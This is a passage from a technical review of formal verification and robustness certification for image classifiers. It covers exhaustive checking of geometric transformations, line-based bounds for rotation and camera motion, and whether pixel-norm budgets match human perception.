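A set that grows polynomially can still be too large to check. With a fixed budget, the L1 and L2 counts are also polynomial in n, because every changed value uses at least one whole step. An L1 budget of 3,060 steps can change at most 3,060 values, so its count grows like n³⁰⁶⁰. For L2, the exponent is 16,256. Only the L-infinity count grows exponentially.

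A very small budget can also allow fewer images than a real-world transformation. With an L2 budget of 1/255, an attacker can move just one colour value by one step. For a CIFAR-10 image, this allows 6,145 images, including the original, compared with 32,512 contrast changes.

Not all real-world changes have short lists of inputs to check. Pei and colleagues give the example of lighting that casts different shadows on an object, which has a much larger search space. They expect that many such spaces will allow only probabilistic checks.

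### What the count determines

The number of images matters most for exhaustive checking, which runs the network once on each image. This method doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it works even on commercial image-recognition services that keep their networks secret. Pei and colleagues paid $0.001 per query for such services and tested them only on transformations with few images to check. At that price, checking one photo costs 20 cents for brightness, about $95 for rotation and $250 for shear. Checking every one-pixel change to a single CIFAR-10 image would cost about $17 million.

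The chance that random testing finds a failure depends on the share of inputs that fail, not on the total number. If a model mislabels 1% of the allowed images, 100 random tries have a 63% chance of finding at least one, whether the set contains 95,496 images or 10³⁷⁸⁰.

Gradient attacks don't depend on the count either, because they follow a gradient towards a wrong label instead of checking every image. A PGD attack with 100 steps computes 100 gradients, and the budget doesn't affect how much computation each one takes. Raising the L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 from 1/255 to 8/255 increases the number of allowed images from about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ to 10³⁷⁸⁰, but it makes the attacker's task easier because the larger ball contains every adversarial example in the smaller one.

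A gradient attack can therefore miss failures even when there are few inputs to check. Pei and colleagues ran a gradient-based search over only 200 brightness values, and VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations. On one network, they saw no obvious pattern in which brightness values caused errors, which may explain why following the gradient worked badly. But the comparison counts total violations, and an attacker needs only one per image. We can't tell from it how many images had violations that the gradient search missed entirely.

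Verifiers based on bounds check the whole set of images without listing them. Interval bound propagation describes the L-infinity ball around a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pairs of limits, regardless of the budget. For L0, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen need only the k largest drops that single pixels can cause. A larger budget can still make a proof fail.

A set with fewer images can be harder to verify. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity budget of 2/255 allows about 10²¹⁴⁷ images, while an L0 budget of three pixels allows only about 10³⁰. Yet α,β-CROWN certified most of the test set for one network under the L-infinity budget, while Deng and colleagues tried FocusBranch on only 10 images under the L0 budget. The networks and time limits differ, so these results don't precisely measure the difficulty of the two budgets, but they do show that the number of images isn't a reliable guide to it.

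The same problem affects real-world transformations. A brightness change between −100 and 100 gives 201 images. If a verifier stores only a lower and an upper limit for each pixel, it must cover every image in which the pixels vary independently by up to 100, including ones where one pixel gets brighter and its neighbour gets darker. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that can be as many as 201¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ images instead of 201. The proof can then fail because of images that no brightness change produces.

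Rotation is worse because it also moves pixels. A 2-degree rotation shifts the corners of a 224 by 224 image by about 5.5 pixels. Near a sharp edge between black and white, a pixel can change from one to the other during the rotation, so its interval covers the whole range from 0 to 255. *Certified geometric robustness* and similar methods reduce this looseness by bounding each pixel between two linear functions of the angle. The bounds for all pixels then depend on the same angle, which excludes many combinations of pixel values that no rotation could produce.

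## Checking real-world transformations

VeriVis runs a vision system on every image in the finite lists from the last section. It needs only the system's output, so in 2017 it could check networks far larger than the verifiers of the time could handle. Other tools cover a whole range of angles or brightness levels at once. They can handle interpolated images, but most of them need the network's weights and must enclose the transformed images in a simpler set.

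### What exhaustive testing found

Pei and colleagues tested twelve transformations. Eight were counted in the last section. The other four replace each pixel with the average, median, minimum (erosion) or maximum (dilation) of a small square around it. The fifteen systems were six ImageNet classifiers, five commercial image-recognition services and four networks that steer a car. A classifier violated the property if its top label changed, and a steering network if its output moved by more than 0.1.

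VeriVis found violations in all fifteen systems. For four of the ImageNet classifiers, the table gives the average number of violations as a share of the longest possible list:

| Network | Brightness | Contrast | Rotation, ±2° | Shear, ±0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 19.7% | 16.5% | 9.2% | 0.3% |
| VGG-19 | 21.2% | 10.8% | 26.5% | 24.6% |
| MobileNet | 11.6% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 0.004% |
| ResNet-50 | 21.5% | 26.4% | 10.2% | 2.5% |

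Each figure is an average over only ten images, so one fragile image can dominate it. VGG-19 averaged 61,593 shear violations per image, while MobileNet averaged 10. Three images on which VGG-19 failed at almost every shear tested would be enough to explain that gap, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the networks.

A wider range can raise the failure rate as well as the number of images. On one of the steering networks, extending the rotation range from ±2 to ±3 degrees increased the number of images by about half, but the average number of violations rose from 1,361 to 3,573.

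Pei and colleagues also counted the images on which VeriVis found no violation at all. They ran MobileNet on 100,000 ImageNet test images with four transformations:

| Transformation | Altered versions per image | Images with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 4 | 28.5% |
| Erosion | 4 | 34.6% |
| Dilation | 4 | 31.0% |
| Reflection | 3 | 32.8% |

MobileNet's ordinary accuracy on these images was 70.7%. This isn't quite comparable with the verified share in the table, because MobileNet may consistently misclassify some of the verified images. The share of images that are both correctly classified and verified is therefore at most the table's figure.

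According to the abstract, VeriVis verified "around 31.7% of the test images" on average. This figure is the mean of the four rows above, so it covers one network and four transformations with three or four versions each. It does not cover rotation or shear.

Computing time explains the choice. Checking one image on VGG-19 with a laptop's graphics processor took 1.1 seconds for reflection, 5 seconds for brightness, 714.5 seconds for rotation and 1,863.5 seconds for shear. At these speeds, checking rotation on 100,000 images would take more than two years.

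### Three comparisons that need care

In the last section, VeriVis found 64.8 times as many violations as a gradient-based search, counting only brightness changes. If the gradient search stops at the first violation on each image, this ratio would equal the average number of failing brightness values per image. That average ranged from about 22 to 90 across the classifiers and steering networks, so a ratio of 64.8 could arise even if the gradient search never missed a vulnerable image.

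Random testing could also find failures easily. If 40 of the 200 brightness values fail, ten random tries have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. Exhaustive testing is therefore most useful on images where no brightness value fails.

Pei and colleagues also combined transformations on MobileNet and found more violations than the product of the separate counts. They conclude that combinations produce new kinds of failure. This may be true, but the product is too low a threshold to support it. If 23 of 200 brightness values and 61 of 400 shifts cause an error on an image, the product is 1,403. But if a pair fails whenever either of its parts would fail alone, about 20,000 pairs fail without any new interaction between brightness and position. A better test would count only the failing pairs in which neither transformation causes an error alone.

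In the third comparison, Pei and colleagues retrained VGG-16 on images that had caused violations, then tested it on ten images altered by average smoothing, brightness changes and translation. The number of violations fell by up to 60.2%. It also fell when the retraining images came from different photographs, so the network had not merely memorised the test cases. But even in the best case about 40% of the violations remained, and because the figure is an average, it doesn't show whether any image became free of them.

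### Transformations as extra layers

*Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) adds the transformation to the front of the network as extra layers. The original image is then fixed, and the only inputs that vary are the transformation's parameters. Their tool, VENUS, gives the longer network to a solver as a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

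For brightness and contrast, each new pixel value is

new value = μ × old value + ν,

where μ controls contrast and ν brightness. The old value is a known number, so the formula is linear in the two parameters and the encoding loses nothing. (It does leave out the cut-off at black and white.)

VENUS encodes translation with one variable for each allowed whole-pixel shift. Exactly one variable must be 1, and the others must be 0. Each new pixel is the sum of the candidate pixels, each multiplied by the variable for its shift. A range of one pixel in each direction has nine shifts, so it needs nine variables.

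Shifting an image by a fraction of a pixel requires interpolation. Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried to encode the interpolation exactly, but this needed more integer variables than the solver could handle. They instead add a layer that lets each pixel's value change independently by up to ρ. If ρ is large enough, the resulting set contains every interpolated image, whichever interpolation method the software uses. It also contains many images that no shift produces, so a counterexample may not correspond to a real shift. The method is complete for the network with these extra layers, but this differs from the original problem whenever ρ is above zero.

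The tests used an MNIST network with 1,481 nodes and 93% accuracy, on 100 images that it labelled correctly. With 200 seconds per image, VENUS could determine whether the network was robust for only 5 images with shifts of up to one pixel, but for 90 with shifts of up to nine pixels, and it was robust for none of these. For the smallest changes of brightness and contrast, VENUS reached a result for all 100 images, and the network was robust for 2. Kouvaros and Lomuscio don't state the value of ρ, so we can't tell how much these results reflect the network's fragility and how much the looseness of the extra layer.

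Some of the results also conflict. For shrinking the image by a factor of 2 to 9, the paper reports 7 robust images. For a factor of 2 to 7, it reports no robust images and 5 of 100 unsettled. Any image that is robust over the larger range must also be robust over the smaller one, so if both tests used the same 100 images, at least two of the verdicts are wrong.

### Why a box around a rotation fails

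Letting each pixel vary independently creates a box, like the L-infinity ball. A small example shows what this costs for rotation. Take a 3 by 3 image whose rows have the values 1, 0.5 and 0 from top to bottom. Rotate it around its centre by an angle θ between −30 and 30 degrees, using bilinear interpolation. The two pixels at the ends of the middle row become

right = 0.5 + 0.5 sin θ,  left = 0.5 − 0.5 sin θ.

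One gets brighter by exactly as much as the other gets darker. Now suppose the classifier's margin is right + left − 0.8:

| Case | Right pixel | Left pixel | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by −30° | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| Not rotated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Rotated by 30° | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Worst corner of the box | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.2 at every angle, so the label never changes. But a box records only that each pixel lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so it also includes an image with both pixels dark, which would require rotating the picture in both directions at once. The network gives that image a different label, so the proof fails, and a better verifier for the network wouldn't help.

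Lines that depend on the angle keep the link. With θ in degrees, both of these bounds hold over the whole range:

right ≥ 0.495 + θ/120,  left ≥ 0.495 − θ/120.

When the verifier adds them, the terms in θ cancel and the margin is at least 0.19. The box is the special case where every line has zero slope.

Splitting the range can also make the box method work. Splitting it into two 30-degree halves still gives a lower limit of −0.05, but with three 20-degree pieces the limit is positive in each piece. Interval-based tools depend heavily on splitting, and they may need an enormous number of pieces for real images.

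### Computing the lines

Super-DeepG, the method in *Certified geometric robustness*, takes an image, a network and a range of angles, and computes a lower and an upper line for each pixel in three steps:

1. It rotates the image by a few sample angles and finds the line that lies below the pixel's sampled values with the smallest average gap. The best line always touches at least one sample, because otherwise it could move up and reduce the gap. Super-DeepG can therefore find it with a direct formula for each sample instead of running a solver.
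2. It computes a limit L on how fast the gap between pixel and line can change with the angle. This matters because the line may cross the true curve between two samples.
3. It cuts the range into short intervals and measures the gap at the middle of each. Within an interval of width w, the gap can't fall below the middle value by more than L × w/2. If this allows a negative gap, Super-DeepG lowers the whole line by that amount.

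For example, if the gap is 0.02 in the middle of a 1-degree interval and changes by at most 0.05 per degree, it could fall to 0.02 − 0.025 = −0.005. Lowering the line by 0.005 makes it a valid lower bound. The upper line works the same way. The lines then become the first layer of the network, and a bound-propagation verifier computes bounds through the remaining layers.

The guarantee covers every angle in the range, including those between the samples, for the stated interpolation method. The bounds are loose where a pixel's value bends sharply as the angle changes, because each bound is a straight line. They also let each pixel vary independently between its two lines. Dividing the range into shorter pieces reduces both problems. On an MNIST network, shortening the pieces from 6 degrees to 1 degree raised the share of images with proofs from 86% to 98%. A 2024 method that uses several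 line segments per bound reached 91% with 6-degree pieces, but it needs a slower solver.

These are the main rotation results from April 2026, with clean accuracy as the ceiling for the certified share:

| Network | Range | Clean accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained with PGD | ±30° | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with PGD | ±10° | 74.0% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained for interval proofs of rotation | ±10° | 80.5% | 63.1% |
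| TinyImageNet, trained for interval proofs of rotation | ±5° | 26.0% | 13.0% |

The first two rows use 100 test images each, and the other two use 10,000. On the MNIST network, Super-DeepG certified every image that the network labelled correctly, at 0.4 seconds per image. It also certified 18% of 100 images for ±5 degrees on a TinyImageNet network from the 2024 verifier competition that had no training against rotation. (The competition's TinyImageNet network had 3.6 million parameters in 2025.)

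FGV, a faster tool based on intervals, matches these figures on the networks trained for it. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, it certified 19% with pieces of 0.0002 degrees and 23% with pieces of 0.00002 degrees. Making the pieces another ten times smaller gave no improvement and took 443 seconds per image, while Super-DeepG certified 65% in 1.9 seconds with pieces of 1 degree. This only partly fits the example above, because the box should shrink towards a single image as the pieces shrink. Something other than the missing link between pixels therefore probably limits FGV to 23%.

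All of these results concern a single transformation of the whole image. Objects in a real scene can move in different ways, as when two robot arms turn in opposite directions, so *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) proposes a method with a separate transformation for each object.

### Camera movement

When a camera turns sideways, parts of the picture move by different amounts, and the result is not a simple rotation or shift. With a focal length of 100 pixels, a turn of 5 degrees moves the centre of the picture by 8.7 pixels and a point 30 pixels to one side by 9.8. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the line-based approach to such changes of perspective. Its formulas assume a flat object, such as a road sign or a runway, with nothing in front of it. They also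 hold for scenes with depth if the camera turns without changing position.

For each pixel, the method computes up to two line segments below the curve and two above. It then passes them to a version of VENUS. The table gives the share of 100 images per dataset that it proved robust:

| Camera change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
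| Yaw, 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Shift along x, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Shift along y, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Shift along z, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Roll and the shift along y do best. Under the paper's assumptions they reduce to an ordinary rotation and a shear, which training often includes. The yaw result depends strongly on the range, with the share on MNIST falling from 76% at 1 degree to 41% at 4 degrees and 0% at 10 degrees.

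These shares are lower bounds on robustness. VENUS is complete for the set enclosed by the line segments, but that set contains images that no camera movement produces, and a counterexample may be one of them. Larger movements bend the pixel curves more and make the set looser, so the method, rather than the networks, may cause part of the decline with yaw. On the traffic signs, 178 queries also timed out. The 0% there means only that the tool proved robustness in no case, although Durand and colleagues note that other work had already found these networks fragile under simple norm budgets.

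Turning a picture leaves empty areas at its edges, and how these are filled can also affect the share of images proved robust. For a yaw of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, that share was 34% with black borders and 42% when the borders repeated nearby image content. On the traffic signs, changing the borders made no difference.

Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier without robustness training that shows a pilot whether the runway is visible. They certified 16% of the test images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

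### Voting over the parameter

Randomized smoothing can add its noise to the transformation's parameter instead of the pixels. For brightness, the program adds one random number to all the pixels of each copy before the vote. Two brightness changes in a row add up, so the earlier L2 formula applies to the brightness value. With noise of 20 levels out of 255 and a vote of 90 to 10, the radius is 10 × 2.56 = 25.6 levels.

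On a CIFAR-10 image, a brightness change of that size has an L2 length of about 5.6, nearly nine times the radius of 0.64 that the same vote gave with pixel noise of 0.5. The certificate allows a larger change because it covers only one direction, so it doesn't protect against any other change of that length.

The argument needs transformations that add up exactly, so that applying two in a row is the same as applying their sum once. Brightness changes stop adding up when pixels reach 0 or 255. Raising a value of 250 by 20 gives 255, and lowering it again by 20 gives 235 instead of the original 250. Rotations don't add up exactly either, because each one interpolates between pixels. Turning a picture by 3 degrees and then by 4 blurs it more than turning it once by 7. A certificate for rotation has to allow for this difference, which reduces the certified radius.

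Smoothing's guarantee is probabilistic, as with pixel noise, and covers only the classifier that votes. For this reason, *Certified geometric robustness* does not use smoothing, since its method is intended for detecting runways during landing. Durand and colleagues note that earlier smoothing methods for camera movement also need a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of the scene.

### Sets in a latent space

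Some changes, such as a face turning or a person putting on glasses, have no convenient formula, but a generative model can learn them from examples. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and its decoder turns a latent vector back into an image. A set of latent vectors can then represent a set of images. The set of vectors might be the straight line between those of two photographs of the same face from different sides.

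The direct approach puts the decoder in front of the classifier and verifies both together. This is slow because the decoder is often a large network. It also checks the decoder's images instead of real ones, so if the decoder can't generate glasses, the proof doesn't cover images with glasses.

In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) avoid using a decoder. They split the classifier in two and train an invertible layer that maps the first part's output to the latent space. The verifier runs this layer backwards on a set of latent points to get a set of features, then passes those features through the second part of the classifier.

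A test on a gender classifier with 72,000 ReLUs covered 100 lines between pairs of 128-by-128-pixel face images. With the largest decoder in front of the classifier, the verifier proved none and left 79 undecided. The new method proved 95 or 96, depending on where the classifier was cut, in under two seconds each. On a ResNet18 for traffic signs, it proved 96 of 100 in about two seconds each.

In the ResNet18 result, the verifier checked only the later part of the network, which had two activation layers with about 1,000 activations. The early layers only produced the features of the two original photographs. The line between those features may pass through features that no real image produces and miss some that real images do. Hanspal and Lomuscio accept that the latent set can be incomplete, and measure how far the encodings of intermediate poses lie from the line. The distances are small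 for most queries, but they were measured on samples and don't prove that every intermediate pose lies close to the line.

Larger sets were much harder to verify. When all the latent numbers could vary at once, the method proved fewer than 10% of queries, even with a budget of 0.01 for each. Its counterexamples also need checking, because on the face images only 34% of them still fooled the full classifier after the decoder turned them into pictures. A short search around each one that failed raised this to 100%.

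Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, also use a decoder, this time to check networks that steer a car. They group the latent vectors by steering action and use α,β-CROWN to check, for example, that every vector in the "left turn" group makes the car steer left. To cover bad conditions, they retrain the generative model on images with rotation, shifts, motion blur and changes in brightness.

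A proof of this kind covers the blurred images that the decoder can produce from that group of vectors, so it doesn't include a blur limit such as "up to 5 pixels". An engineer who needs a stated limit would have to show separately that the decoder produces every image blurred within that limit. VeriVis has an explicit limit, because the engineer chooses the largest smoothing square and the program tests every size up to it.

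## Whether norm budgets cover the changes that matter

A proof of robustness covers only the input changes that its specification allows. An engineer who wants a classifier to withstand noise, tilted cameras and tampering needs to know how far a proof for one budget extends to other budgets and to changes that no budget describes.

### Converting between norms

If an attacker changes s entries by the same amount a, the L1 size of the change is a × s, the L2 size is a × √s and the L-infinity size is a. The three agree when only one entry changes and differ most when every entry changes equally. For any change v to an image with n entries,

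‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁,  ‖v‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖v‖∞  and  ‖v‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖v‖₂.

(If only k entries change, k can replace n.) A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, and √3072 is about 55.4. The table gives the largest size, in each measure, of a change within the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, for an image whose pixel values leave enough room:

| Budget | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96 | 1,024 |
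| L2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 | 1,024 |
| L1, 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 | 1,024 |
| L0, 10 pixels | 1 | 5.48 | 30 | 10 |

Apart from the budgets themselves, every figure exceeds the usual budget for its column, so none of the four sets contains another.

Smaller budgets do convert from L2 to L-infinity. A proof for an L2 budget of 0.5 also covers L-infinity changes up to 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.009, a little over 2/255. The opposite conversion is impractical, because the L-infinity budget must be at least as large as the largest change the L2 budget allows to a single pixel value. That requires an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey.

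### Networks trained for one norm

In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) trained networks to be provably robust under one norm, then measured their certified accuracy under three. The L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets were 0.3, 1 and 2 on MNIST; 8/255, 0.5 and 1 on CIFAR-10; and 1/255, 36/255 and 72/255 on TinyImageNet.

| Dataset | Trained for | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
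|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L-infinity | 98.7% | 92.1% | 69.6% | 38.9% |
| MNIST | L2 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% |
| TinyImageNet | L-infinity | 28.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 12.9% |
| TinyImageNet | L2 | 36.2% | 2.9% | 30.6% | 23.5% |

The zeros are unsurprising given the inequalities, since the corners of the L-infinity box lie at L2 distances of up to 8.4 from an MNIST image and 1.74 from a CIFAR-10 image, while the L2 budgets were only 1 and 0.5. But a zero means that the verifier could not prove robustness for any image, not that an attack succeeded on every image. The verifier may have failed because a network that never trained on L-infinity bounds can be hard to bound over a box.

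The evidence from attacks is firmer for L1, because Croce and Hein's attacks removed most of the L1 robustness reported for two defences trained only against L-infinity perturbations.

By contrast, *Adversarial examples and where to find them* reports that L-infinity threat models are "surprisingly effective" at improving robustness in other norms. The evidence is a set of robustness curves, which plot the share of vulnerable inputs against the size of the budget. Both findings can be true, because training against L-infinity can move the nearest L2 adversarial example further away than in an ordinary network but still leave it within an L2 distance of 0.5.

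### Where norms and people disagree

Shifting a 10 by 10 white square one pixel to the right on a 32 by 32 black image turns ten pixels white and ten black. This changes 60 colour values, three per pixel, by the full range of 1. The L1 size of the change is 60, the L2 size is 7.7 and the L-infinity size is 1. All four usual budgets exclude the shifted image, though most people would call it the same picture.

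Slightly rotating and shifting a real photograph can also exceed the usual L2 budget. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured the changes in two CIFAR-10 images that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted until a network mistook a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed. The L2 distance from the original was at least 15.83, more than thirty times the usual budget, and the L-infinity distance was at least 0.87.

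A norm budget can also allow changes that should alter the classifier's answer. Suppose a distant traffic light takes up four pixels, and an attacker turns them from pure red to pure green. Each pixel changes two colour values by 1, so the L0 size is 4 and the L1 size is 8, both within the usual budgets. The robustness property requires the classifier to give the same answer before and after the change, so a classifier that correctly reads red and then green violates it.

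Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, used MNIST digits to argue that L-infinity handles some of these cases better than the other norms. One 3 and one 7 differ in only 63 of 784 pixels, and a 7 and a 9 are 19.9 apart in L1 and 3.21 apart in L2. Noise that changes every pixel by 0.3 leaves a digit readable, but the noise has an L1 size of 235 and an L2 size of 8.4. L0, L1 and L2 therefore all place the noisy digit further from the original than a digit from another class. Under L-infinity, the noise has size 0.3, while the digits from other classes are about 1 away. Goodfellow adds that L0 and L1 can do better on other examples.

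### Asking people for labels

Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small norm guarantees that people see the same thing. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 small images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool only a network, and a third saw images altered to fool both the network and people. For L0, a member of the team edited digits by hand. For L2 and L-infinity, an algorithm searched for changes that fooled the network while making the image look less like the original. The last three columns give the average accuracy of the participants:

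| Measure | Dataset | Size of the change | Unaltered | Fools network only | Meant to fool both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | MNIST | 4.5 to 4.9% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The most striking result is for L0, where changing about 35 pixels was enough to turn most digits into different digits. Participants were nearly as confident in these answers as in their other answers. Existing attacks changed about as many pixels.

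The CIFAR-10 rows are less relevant to current practice because the L-infinity budget of 0.1 is more than three times the usual 8/255, and the L2 budget of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. Sharif and colleagues concede that smaller budgets may make it impossible to fool people. Their results therefore don't show that the usual CIFAR-10 budgets for L2 and L-infinity allow a change of meaning.

### Just-noticeable differences

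People notice many changes to an image long before they would label it differently, so *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured the point at which a change becomes visible. Participants saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels, and pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step until they could just see it. The researchers enrolled 68 people and kept the 42 who passed every attention check.

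If people judged changes by some Lp norm, all just-visible changes to a photograph would have the same size in that norm. Two changes that each move 288 colour values by a levels have the same Lp size for every p, so under any of these norms both would become visible at the same a. On the cat, participants noticed a change to 288 random red values at a median of 62 levels out of 255, but noticed a change to 288 red values around the eyes at 37. Colour also mattered, since the median on the panda was 57.5 levels when the 288 changes fell on the red values of separate pixels and 31 when they covered all three colours of 96 pixels.

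Participants noticed an FGSM perturbation of the panda at a median L1 size of 1,068,581 levels, an average of almost exactly 4 levels for each of the photograph's 268,203 colour values. When every value instead moved towards mid-grey, the median was 9.5 levels per value. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is therefore at the edge of visibility for the FGSM perturbation but well below it for the shift towards grey. Ordinary viewers may be less sensitive, because they can't flip back to the original photograph as the participants could.

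Among the measures Sen and colleagues compared, the L3 norm varied least across the just-visible images, but it still varied considerably. The study used only three photographs, so it is much better evidence against an exact match with any norm than for L3 in particular.

### Perceptual distances

Sharif and colleagues found that replacing the norm with structural similarity (SSIM), a measure built to match human vision, still leaves both kinds of error. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and gives 1 for identical images. The slightly rotated horse scored only 0.36. A portrait of the actress Judi Dench scored 0.95 against a version with Daniel Craig's face swapped in, but only 0.87 against a noisy copy of itself.

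Combining distance measures doesn't automatically help. Requiring an image to be close to the original in every measure still excludes small rotations if they exceed the budget for any one measure, and requiring closeness in only one measure still allows a face swap if it falls within any one budget.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a distance called LPIPS instead. It compares two images by passing them through a neural network, normalising the values inside each layer, and taking the L2 distance between the results. In an online study covering seven types of adversarial change, LPIPS correlated well with how visible people found the changes. A budget on LPIPS includes most L2, L-infinity and spatial attacks, but not a conspicuous patch that leaves the object recognisable.

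The weakness is that an adversary can attack the measuring network too. Sen and colleagues measured the distance between two images in the last hidden layer of Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier. For the macaw, just-visible random red dots gave a median distance of 1.8, while a just-visible PGD perturbation gave 13.6. They had designed the PGD perturbation against that same classifier, so it increased the distance as well as changing the label. LPIPS uses all the layers, so it may be less affected.

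An attacker would want the reverse, a small measured distance for a change that people find large. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) warn that an attacker could fool the classifier and the measuring network together, and they call any certificate that relies on such a network unsound. "Unsound" seems too strong, because a verifier could correctly prove a property for every image within an LPIPS budget, even if those images might not look alike to people. Images within a norm ball might not look alike either, but norm balls have the advantage that anyone can work out exactly which images they contain, and that verifiers can handle them.

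### Norm balls as a minimum test

Mangal and colleagues take up two objections to norm budgets. One is that the budgets are too weak, because real attackers don't stay within them. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed eyeglasses and traffic-sign recognition with patches on stop signs. The other is that the budgets are too strong, because setting every pixel independently requires complete control over the input. An attacker has that control when uploading an image file, but not when putting a sticker on a sign.

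They reply that robustness within a small norm ball is a minimal requirement. The perturbation has no meaning to a person, so if it changes the label, the network must be relying on something irrelevant. They compare this to a classifier that labels a cat "dog" because the picture contains a tennis ball. The fault is real even if no attacker ever exploits it, and a network that can't withstand faint noise can't be called robust to everything that people overlook.

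This works only if the budget is small enough to preserve the true label. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy against every attacker within the budget, provided that images with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and no allowed change alters the true label. The usual L0 and L1 budgets violate the second condition because they allow changes that alter the true label of the red traffic light, so a prediction counted as a failure there may be correct. For L2 and L-infinity on CIFAR-10, the usual budgets are small enough that a failure is almost certainly a real error.

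A pass means much less, since the shifted square and the rotated dog both lie outside the ball. Mangal and colleagues nevertheless call norm robustness the "bedrock" of other kinds of robustness. That claim is partly about methods, since verifiers for rotation put a budget on the angle instead of the pixels and then reuse the same bounds. Whether a network robust to pixel changes also resists rotation is a separate empirical question.

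### Training for several norms at once

Jiang and colleagues tried to produce networks that are provably robust under several norms at once. They measured union accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and on which a verifier proves it robust under all three of L-infinity, L2 and L1. Union accuracy depends on which images pass each test as well as how many. If a network is robust to L-infinity changes on 50 of 100 images and to L2 changes on 50, its union accuracy for those two norms is 50% if the images are the same and 0% if the two sets don't overlap.

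Their framework, CURE, trains on L-infinity and L2 changes in several ways:

- CURE-Joint adds the two losses together.
- CURE-Max uses whichever loss is larger.
- CURE-Random applies one norm to half of each batch of images and the other norm to the rest.
- CURE-Scratch starts from CURE-Max and adds a penalty when the margins under the two norms follow different patterns on images that already pass one test. It also mixes in the part of ordinary training that pulls the weights in the same direction.
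- CURE-Finetune takes a network trained for L-infinity and briefly retrains it with the same penalty.

On CIFAR-10, with the same budgets as before, the results were:

| Training | Union | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 3.5% | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| L2 only | 0.0% | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% |
| CURE-Joint | 21.4% | 51.3% | 23.9% | 34.0% | 38.6% |
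| CURE-Max | 16.8% | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% |
| CURE-Random | 24.0% | 53.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| CURE-Scratch | 26.3% | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% |
| CURE-Finetune | 29.3% | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% |

CURE-Finetune has the best union accuracy, 29.3%, far above that of a network trained for either norm alone. Compared with the L2 network, however, it loses nearly half of both the certified L2 accuracy and the clean accuracy.

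On MNIST, union accuracy rose from 38.5% to 70.5%. The abstract gives CURE's improvement as "to 32.0%", but that is the gain in percentage points. On TinyImageNet, union accuracy rose from 12.9% to 23.5%, and the simple CURE-Random did best. Nearly all the certified figures for that dataset are multiples of 1/170, which suggests a sample of about 170 images. CURE-Random's lead of 1.1 points over CURE-Scratch would then be two images.

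### Rotations, patches and other attacks

Networks hardened against L-infinity can still fail on small rotations and shifts, as Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) note in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. Jiang and colleagues checked whether multi-norm training helps, although none of their networks had trained on such changes. They used FGV, the fast interval-based verifier, on the CIFAR-10 networks:

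| Training | Average | Rotation ±10° | Rotation ±2°, shear ±2% | Scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 28.1% | 27.8% | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| L2 only | 12.2% | 36.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
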